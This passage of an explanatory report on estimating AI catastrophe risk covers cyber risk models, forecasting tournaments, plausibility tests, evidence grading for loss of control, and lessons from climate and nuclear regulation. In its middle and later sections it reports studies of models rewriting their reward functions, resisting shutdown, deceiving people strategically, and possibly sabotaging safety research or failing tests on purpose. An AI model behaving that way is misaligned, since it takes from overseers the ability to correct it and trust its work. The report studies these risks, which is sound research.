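Experts then translate test results into changes in the baseline. The analysts ask them to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI system can solve and to estimate, for example, how many groups would attack if they had full use of that system. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. The ransomware scenario has ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

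Human experts did this for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary experts to play. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In the last step, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. For each run, it picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's ranges.

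### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher when attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI available in October 2025. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top state hackers. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the AI estimators expected current tools to hinder skilled attackers. The estimators also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average without any real change in the threat.

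For small-business ransomware, the AI estimators' answers produced these ranges:

| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group each year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Expected annual loss, AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Expected annual loss, AI that solves all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

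The first three rows are for the AI of October 2025. The high estimate of the loss with that AI is about 200 times the low one, even though there are many past cases of ransomware. The range covers only uncertainty about the average loss, so losses in a single bad year could exceed the highest estimate.

The human experts who studied the same scenario expected AI to increase the loss much more than the AI estimators did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but the AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70 percent lower. Both groups made odd mistakes. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and the AI estimators sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve harder tasks. Nobody can say which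 group was more accurate, because no data link scores on these tests to the amount of crime.

Some of the links are also weak in principle. The researchers tied the chance of collecting a ransom to the hacking puzzles because some of the puzzles involve cryptography. They admitted that neither set of tasks was ideal for this.

Other simplifications bias the results in both directions, so nobody knows whether the totals are too high or too low. The risk models assume that attackers can get round an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods, which makes the estimated losses too high if either assumption is wrong. The models probably understate rare, enormous losses, which experts find hard to include in an average. They also leave out the tendency of more successful crimes to attract more criminals, which makes the estimates too low. Suppose, with invented figures,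 that 1,000 and 3,000 attacks are equally likely, and so are success rates of 2 and 6 percent. If the two are unrelated, the average number of successes is 2,000 × 4 percent, or 80. If the higher numbers always occur together, it is 100.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the results could help set priorities and that publishing numbers lets critics see exactly which estimate they dispute.

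### Threats with less data

Cybercrime is a favourable case because there are many past incidents and analysts can measure most of the harm in dollars. The method is also meant to cover biological weapons and loss of control of AI systems, but Murray and colleagues have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. Loss of control cannot happen without AI, so analysts have no ordinary baseline for it.

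For biological weapons, some researchers make the estimate conditional on a test result. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who suppose, for instance, that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science students able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. This separates the students' success, which an experiment could measure, from matters of judgement, such as how many people would try.

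Another approach avoids probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues also describe, drew on more than 12,000 cyber incidents to choose typical attacks. They looked for steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and asked how much AI reduces the resources each one needs. A developer can use the results to see where AI helps attackers most, but not to estimate how much damage to expect.

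### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

A risk model covers only the scenarios on its list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list and quantify the additions. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of, and recommends that institutions keep moving events out of the last group.

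Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, it asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The scenario specified the bomb's size, the wind speed and the contaminated area. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

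Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeating cycle for AI. An agency writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The agency adds these figures to those for events that have already occurred, publishes the result and writes another scenario. Leaving aside slow, continuous losses, the total is

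estimated annual loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂

where λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. The first term covers events that have happened and the second covers events that people have only imagined.

The paper's main mathematical result is that analysts who don't write scenarios systematically underestimate expected annual losses on average. If such an analyst has probability π of noticing an imagined threat, the estimate is too low by an average of (1 − π)λ₂ξ₂, where λ₂ξ₂ is the expected annual loss from that threat. For example, a disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and a cost of $50 billion adds $50 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of thinking of it would underestimate that loss by $40 million on average.

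This result depends on the underwriters' figures being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which make the estimate less certain without pushing it up or down. But if the true chance in the example were one in 100,000, the disaster would add only $0.5 million to the expected loss. Leaving it out would understate the expected loss by that $0.5 million, while using the underwriters' figure would overstate it by $49.5 million.

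Carpenter and colleagues consider that a frightening story could lead people to exaggerate a risk and ban a useful technology. They would keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. They assume, but do not test, that underwriters can recognise exaggeration well enough for this to work.

The insurance exercise also offers less support for estimating probability than for estimating damage, because it mainly asked insurers how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that was. The precise details that help insurers estimate damage also complicate the probability. A bomb at that corner at that hour is far less likely than a radioactive bomb somewhere in the United States, so underwriters would have to know which similar attacks to count as the same threat.

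Carpenter and colleagues write an AI scenario of this kind, in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. They report no underwriters' estimate of its probability or cost. The proposal is therefore untested for AI, and they say the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it. Even without reliable probabilities, a detailed scenario could show a developer or a government where someone could have stopped the attack, but it could also make them overconfident that they have thought of everything.

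### What forecasters got right and wrong

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants on threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Structured debate barely narrowed the gap. A safeguard that is worth its cost only if the probability is above 1 percent would be justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

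Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four concerned AI milestones. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
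| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. How much this should raise our trust in the experts depends on whether the four outcomes in the table were independent. If they were, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in AI than expected could explain all four. If we treat them as a single surprise and use the averages, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

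The experts were too optimistic about other technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI because they expected rapid progress in every technology, and it happened in AI.

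Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued existing trends, or even one that assumed no change. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

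People who forecast the near future well had no consistent view of the long-term risks, which is the most important result for extinction estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of those risks were all close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a good record on ordinary questions can't validate forecasts of rare disasters. In this tournament, one couldn't even use forecasters' records to choose a side in the disagreement. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

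### Ranking threats

Neither the risk models nor the forecasters have yet produced a credible probability for an AI catastrophe. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a stable scientific consensus, which they blamed on the pace of technical change. Supporters of the strictest standard are therefore right about the current evidence, but a probability that is too weak for one purpose can still be good enough for another.

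A team can rank two threats reliably only if their estimates are far apart. Suppose each estimate has a range as wide as the one for small-business ransomware, where the high figure is 200 times the low one. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle estimates must differ by a factor of about 18 for the team to be 90 percent sure which threat is larger. The team could safely rank a threat with an expected loss of $2 billion a year above one of $20 million, but not above one of $500 million.

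A ranking of two threats is more reliable if the same people estimate both by the same method, because many of their errors will then be similar. If a team compares human estimates for one threat with AI estimates for another, the difference might only reflect that the humans were more worried. Comparing ransomware with sabotage by an AI system is harder still, because past crimes provide a baseline only for ransomware. For that comparison, broad bands are about as precise as the evidence allows.

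### Detecting change

Risk models are better suited to showing whether a threat is growing than how large it is. If analysts assume three times as many criminal groups as there are, their loss estimates will be three times too high both before and after a new AI system appears, but the error won't change the ratio between the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the most likely loss almost doubles, from $103 million to $196 million, when the AI system can solve all the test tasks. The wide ranges around those figures overlap, but much of the uncertainty affects both figures.

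An increase can still be false, or a real one can go unnoticed. The apparent fall in espionage losses came partly from the way the AI estimators stated their uncertainty. Also, once AI systems solve every task in a test, a risk model built on those tasks can't register further improvement. During 2025, the best Cybench score among the systems that Murray and colleagues mention rose from about 20 percent to between 55 and 60 percent. Their figures for current AI are already more than a year old.

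Analysts can check risk estimates against real losses. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and reported damage stays flat, they have reason to re-examine their estimates. They also have to find out whether defences improved, since better defences could keep losses down even if AI helped attackers as much as predicted. For catastrophes, a record of losses will not accumulate in time to be useful.

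A developer that had used the superforecasters' predictions in 2022 to schedule reviews of its safeguards would probably have scheduled them too late. It would do better to hold each review when an AI system passes a chosen test, because it can observe the result and doesn't have to predict the date.

### Showing that a risk is below a limit

To show that a risk is acceptably low, a developer needs a reliable upper bound, but this is the least reliable part of the estimate under current methods. If a regulator limited expected losses from small-business ransomware to $2 billion a year, the AI estimators' high figure of $1.75 billion would be under the limit. The human experts expected much larger increases, so whether the system passes could depend on which group the developer asks. Scenarios missing from the list would add to the total in either case.

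The absence of past attacks usually puts only a weak upper bound on their probability. If a type of attack hasn't happened in 50 years and its annual chance has stayed constant, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance is below about 6 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.01 percent would require about 30,000 years without an attack. New AI systems also make it less reasonable to assume that the chance has stayed constant.

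Testing a single necessary step can give a more reliable figure, because an attack can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If novices using an AI system complete that step at most 1 percent of the time, each attempt has at most a 1 percent chance of success, however easy the other steps are. With ten attempts a year, this still allows one success every ten years on average. If the developer also finds that at most 1 percent of those who reach a later step can complete it, the bound falls to one success in 10,000 attempts, or one every thousand years.

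This argument works only if attackers have no way around the tested steps and the people in the test are as capable as real attackers. The test also has to be repeated for each new AI system. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to an AI model made little difference. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the AI. For sabotage, the developer must also consider that the AI system may fail a step on purpose.

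## Whether plausibility can rule anything out

Nobody yet has a credible probability for an AI catastrophe, so a developer may have to rely on plausibility to decide which threats to examine. The main objection is that a clever writer can make anything plausible. In one invented example, millions of people let an AI model plan their meals. The model recommends the same grain to all of them, and the price of that grain triples. Riots bring down the government of a nuclear-armed country, and a rebel faction seizes some of the weapons. Each event could cause the next, and food riots and coups have both happened before. If this story counts as plausible, thousands of similar stories will too.

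### Five possible tests

The simplest test is whether the writer can give a complete causal path. The test excludes "the model might somehow end civilisation", but an imaginative writer can quickly supply the missing path.

A team can also ask whether anyone could simulate the steps. Testers could request a million meal plans and count how many recommend the same grain, but they couldn't simulate the coup. Requiring every step to be testable this way would exclude any threat that works through markets or politics, however serious.

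Another test is whether each step of a threat scenario fits known mechanisms. A virus that killed only people called Smith would fail this test, because a surname has no biological effect. The test is less useful for an AI system's motives, which developers don't fully understand.

Judging threats by historical analogy favours those that resemble past events. The grain story has many precedents, so it ranks above sabotage by an AI system, for which the closest precedents involve human saboteurs.

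The strictest test requires evidence for each step. The grain story fails at once, because nobody has shown that a model would give millions of people the same advice or that prices would triple if it did. Here is how the story compares with two of the standing scenarios:

| Test | Grain story | Novice seeking a biological weapon | Sabotage of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete causal path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
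| Steps that people can simulate | The first only | Some | Most of the model's part |
| Fit with known mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Historical analogy | Close | Partial | Human saboteurs only |
| Evidence for each step | None for the first | For some steps | For some steps, in artificial settings |

The grain story does better than sabotage on two of the tests, and only the last test clearly counts against it. But neither of the serious threats has evidence for every step, so a team using the last test has to decide how much evidence is enough.

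### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Uuk and colleagues published a method for grading such evidence in October 2026. They applied it to loss of control, which they define as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They concentrated on systems that resist human oversight in order to gain power. Their grid combines the quality of the evidence with its direction:

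| Quality of evidence | Evidence supports the risk | Evidence counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Low | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Very low | Speculative | Speculative |

The researchers took eight properties of AI systems from published threat models and chose 19 studies that had tested for them. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 assessments. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each test measured the right property, whether it covered all the important aspects, and whether the result would hold in real use. On each question, they rated the study reasonable, cautionary or insufficient.

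A single insufficient rating made the evidence speculative. Without one, a study needed at least two reasonable ratings to count as high-quality evidence. These were the results:

| Property | What the AI system does | For | Against | Speculative | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and acts on its own | 2 | 0 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and maintains the copies | 1 | 1 | 0 | Speculative |
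| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues an unintended goal that worked in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its training rewards it | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Uses knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 2 | 3 | 1 | Weakly implausible |
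| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to achieve something | 4 | 1 | 2 | Weakly plausible |

Most of the supporting evidence came from artificial experiments. In one of the reward-hacking studies, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. The models then rewrote their own reward functions less than 1 percent of the time, though nobody had trained them to do so, and further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. Uuk and colleagues accept that this shows what models can do, but not that they would do it without such unusual training.

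Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed 16 major models in invented crises and found that models would act to avoid being shut down. The models had only two choices, and only the harmful one preserved their goal. They may therefore have been solving the problem they were given, without any drive to preserve themselves.

Overall, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that some evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the risk is low. They don't combine the eight judgements into one for the whole threat, because nobody knows how the properties would interact.

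The labels depend heavily on the raters. According to the paper's own analysis, stricter raters could call six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous ones could find all eight at least weakly plausible. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of the scores, but much of that agreement could be chance, because they gave the middle rating almost 80 percent of the time. Their agreement is only 0.24 on one statistic that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, but 0.67 on another designed for such lopsided ratings.

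The grid can also make a property look more plausible just because fewer people have tested it. Autonomous replication had a better supporting study than goal misgeneralisation did, but it received the lower label because a second study had conflicting results.

The grid excluded nothing when used as a test for admission. Uuk and colleagues treat weak evidence as a reason to look for more, so even a speculative property stays under study. A developer could reasonably drop a threat if a property it required were highly implausible. Only one study, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), provided evidence strong enough for this, finding that models failed tests of situational awareness. Other studies had conflicting results, and all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the finding is weak evidence about the systems developers are building now.

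Better evidence may be hard to get. Nobody could responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it spread, and none of the 19 studies received a reasonable rating for how well its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same evidence for every type of risk. This keeps regulators from overlooking a threat because it is dangerous to test, but it also gives writers an excuse for having no evidence.

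### Opposite effects and other causes

A team can reject some scenarios without grading any evidence. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), by the philosopher who devised the dying lake example, examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which take the form "A can lead to B, and B would be terrible, so we shouldn't do A". The paper is about nanotechnology, which people have said could lead to mind control or cure major diseases.

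Such arguments are sometimes sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down.

But people can invent any number of these arguments. Almost anything we do could cause a conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which arguments deserve attention.

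One test is whether A could also lead to something good that is at least as plausible and important as the feared harm. If so, the possibility of harm isn't enough to reject A. For example, a drug-carrying nanodevice might prove toxic after years of use, but it might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. In the case of the visitor with the pistol, there is no comparable benefit.

The other test is for alternative causes. If the harm is just as plausible without A, it gives us no reason to avoid A. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but Hansson replies that any useful new technology might do that. The grain story also fails this test, since a television chef or a drought could raise the price of a grain too.

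If all we knew was that a model could sabotage a company's safety research, that wouldn't justify keeping models out of the research altogether. Using a model could also have the opposite effect, because it might find a dangerous flaw that human researchers would miss. There are also alternative causes of bad research, since people can sabotage it or make mistakes.

But several of the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded found models deceiving people in pursuit of a goal, though under artificial conditions. A single model might also do much of a company's research, so its sabotage could affect many projects at once, while a dishonest employee would usually affect only a few. These facts distinguish the threat from ordinary bad research. They still don't justify a ban, because the possible benefit remains, but they do support checking the model's work. The checks would keep most of the benefit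 and also catch honest mistakes.

For any harm someone imagines a model causing, such as creating a plague, it is just as easy to imagine the opposite effect, such as creating the cure. Hansson allows two possibilities to cancel out when nobody can tell which is more plausible, but not when there is evidence that one is more likely. The same reasoning weakens the offer in Pascal's mugging, because the stranger might just as well reward people who refuse.

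*Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) includes the two tests in a longer procedure. People first look for possibilities pointing in different directions and use science to refute or refine them. After applying the two tests, they treat a remaining possibility as more serious if it is novel, has no clear limits in space or time, or would disturb a complex system. Finally, they look for a decision that they could defend in retrospect, however things turned out. A company could probably defend paying people to repeat some of a model's safety research even if no sabotage ever occurred, but it would have more trouble defending a decision to check nothing if sabotage did occur.

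### Why detail is convincing

Asking for a step-by-step account creates its own problem, because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 142 students about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

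Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second answer, which can't be the more probable one because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Training made it less common, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it on a similar version of the question.

Professional forecasters did something similar in July 1982, when Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14 percent. They asked a second group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a complete suspension of relations, and that group's average was 0.47 percent. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so the first group couldn't have taken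 the question to mean a suspension without an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause. A Soviet invasion of Poland would make a break in US-Soviet relations quite likely, and that thought raises people's estimate that both will happen. Similarly, a safety team may think a scenario is more likely if it explains why a model turned against its developer, even though adding the explanation means the scenario covers fewer cases.

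The arithmetic shows how quickly detail reduces a probability. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent

People also make the opposite mistake of underestimating an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a threat has twenty independent paths, each with a 1 percent chance of success. A team that looked at them one by one might dismiss them all, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

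1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

Both results assume that the steps or paths are independent. If a capable enough model would succeed at all ten steps and a weaker one would fail them all, the chance of the whole scenario could be as high as 80 percent. If all twenty paths relied on the same rare flaw, the total chance might be only 1 percent.

Detail can also be informative. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and the average estimate was 2.2 percent. Another group, asked about a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California, gave an average of 3.1 percent. The question told the second group about a cause that the first group may have overlooked. The second group's estimate may have been reasonable, in which case the first group's was too low.

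A team that learns of a path to harm from a detailed scenario should still estimate the likelihood of the broader threat. Likewise, showing that one detailed scenario can't happen rules out only that path, and the harm may still come about by another.

### How a climate scenario became a forecast

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether plausible scenarios need probabilities. In 2000, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people needed to know how likely global warming was in order to combat it. Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied with Grubler in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that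 researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

Wigley and Raper (2001) soon supplied the missing probabilities. They assumed that all 35 scenarios were equally likely so that they could estimate the probability of different amounts of warming. The IPCC (2007) later described this as the most controversial assumption in their work. It made the results depend on how many scenarios of each type had been written. If the scenario writers had added five more high-emissions scenarios, the expected warming would have gone up without any new evidence.

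In *The Case for Climate Change Action*, his 2003 testimony to the US Senate, Schneider showed why decision-makers need probabilities. He took 3.5°C of warming as a dangerous level and compared a scenario dominated by fossil fuels with one dominated by cleaner technology. For each, he used a low, a middle and a high estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. With fossil fuels, both the middle and the high estimates led to dangerous warming before 2100, which implies a chance of at least 50 percent. With cleaner technology, the high estimate also led to dangerous warming, which implies a chance of at least 10 percent. A decision-maker could not combine these into an overall chance without estimating how likely each emissions scenario was.

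Emissions depend partly on decisions that governments will make after reading the projections, which is a good reason to hesitate before saying so. The IPCC recorded both sides of the argument in 2007. Some researchers wanted experts to provide probabilities, because decision-makers would otherwise invent their own without the usual methods for controlling bias. Others thought the uncertainty was so deep that probabilities might misrepresent it.

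RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, shows what can happen when readers have to judge likelihood for themselves. Modellers published it in 2011 as the highest of four emissions pathways, again without a probability. Many researchers then used it as a baseline for a world without climate policy and called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the expected future. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the scenario, argues in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that this misuse grew because nobody corrected it early. A safety team that circulates a vivid account of AI sabotage could cause the same confusion unless it says whether it expects the events or only wants to test its safeguards against them.

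Climate modellers now regard the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as implausible. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues introduced new scenarios with lower maximum emissions in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They write that the old high emission levels "have become implausible" (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death of RCP8.5*). Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives three reasons: recent emissions have mostly followed a middle scenario, renewable energy has become cheaper and grown faster than expected, and governments have adopted some climate policies.

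President Trump presented the change as an admission by the UN's top climate committee that its projections had been wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) replied that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and has published no such statement. A scenario can also be plausible when it is written and become implausible as evidence accumulates, but critics think RCP8.5 was a poor choice from the start. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), Pielke traces the objection to its assumptions back to a 1995 paper on the long decline in the carbon intensity of energy.

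Modellers did eventually exclude the climate scenario as implausible, but it took 15 years and a large body of data on energy and emissions. AI developers have no comparable data on sabotage by an AI system. Excluding the scenario also didn't rule out the outcome people feared. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of scenario modellers, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new highest scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

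The argument is now about that scenario. Its designers say it explores what would happen if politics and technology departed sharply from current trends, and Pielke questions whether even that is plausible. In September 2026, a *New York Times* opinion article called the new scenarios "forecasts", and Pielke objected that they were not.

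## How nuclear, environmental and financial regulators drew the line

Regulators of nuclear power, the environment, banks and aircraft had to decide which disasters to consider long before AI developers did. Some relied on plausibility and others on probability, and most changed their rules after an accident, a crisis or a lawsuit.

### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to estimate how much radiation the public would receive in the "maximum credible accident". *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) defines this as the accident with the worst consequences of any credible accident in the plant's lifetime. Applicants usually assumed that much of the reactor's core would melt, but that the containment building around it would leak only slightly. According to Mounfield, the industry commonly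 used the phrase until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

Deciding which accidents were credible required judgement but no estimate of probability. Applicants' estimates varied widely, and in 1959 a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both regulated and promoted the industry, admitted that its judgements about sites were subjective. In 1962 the AEC set the amount of core damage applicants should assume and limited the dose to someone at the plant's boundary to 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over the whole body in two hours. The AEC meant this as an interim measure, but in 2019 Parillo, an engineer at the agency that now regulates American reactors, was still asking for a stricter public limit.

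In a 1961 draft rule, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) aimed to prevent a catastrophic number of deaths even in an accident "not normally considered credible". Several commenters objected to the wording, and the AEC left this aim out of the final rule. It still made companies build reactors some distance from large towns, because accidents worse than those it considered credible were "conceivable, although highly improbable". The distance gave people some protection from accidents that nobody had analysed.

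Engineers also designed each plant to survive a fixed list of "design-basis accidents", such as a sudden loss of cooling water. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes a problem with this approach that emerged in 1966, when experts realised that a melting core in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. A task force recommended making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC then shifted its research from molten cores to cooling systems, and an industry group argued that nobody needed to study extreme accidents. This made it harder to check whether a meltdown really was not credible.

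### The first probability estimates

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a major reactor accident could kill 3,400 people if emergency cooling and containment both failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million for each year a reactor operates. The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

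In the 1960s, attempts to improve on the poll went badly. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a reactor would have at most one major accident every 500 years. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two major accidents a year. A second estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The contractor's figure was 200,000 times the top of that range. The AEC's staff thought the estimates were useless, and the agency didn't publish them.

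Reactor manufacturers had a reason to produce low risk estimates. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the figure "nonsense". Experts in three countries put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Multiplying the failure rates of several backups can produce a figure as low as General Electric's, but this is valid only if the backups fail independently. At a West German reactor, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays.

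The AEC also left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its environmental reviews because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million. The Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to support that figure with more than judgement.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to produce a better estimate. His team combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and works back through the combinations of broken pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. An event tree starts with a mishap and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. For an accident that gets past two safety systems, the calculation is

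accidents per year = mishaps per year × chance that the first system fails × chance that the second fails if the first has

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100 (these figures are invented). If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core loses cooling once in 10 million years. But if a fire or shared defect also has a one-in-1,000 chance of disabling both pumps, the accident becomes eleven times as likely.

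AEC leaders hoped the study would reassure the public. In May 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen told them that a core melt with serious health effects had a chance of about one in a million. The draft published in August 1974 put the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, rather than from the large accidents regulators had concentrated on.

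The final report, published in 1975, opened with a summary comparing reactors with more familiar dangers. According to the press release, a nearby resident's chance of a fatal injury from a reactor accident was one in five billion a year. Critics objected that the summary compared well-measured risks, such as aeroplane crashes, with very uncertain ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator that year, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated their margins of error.

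In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it let its staff use the method to compare accidents where they had enough data. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply to the critics, argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

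Two months after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. Rasmussen's team had singled out this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse.

By a rough count, American power reactors had then operated for about 500 reactor-years. If the chance of a core melt was really one in 17,000 per reactor-year, there was only about a 3 percent chance of one happening by then:

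500 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 0.03

The accident was therefore some evidence that the study's total was too low, though one accident can't establish the true rate. The study had been more useful for showing which weaknesses to fix, and the same may prove true of Murray and colleagues' risk models for cyberattacks.

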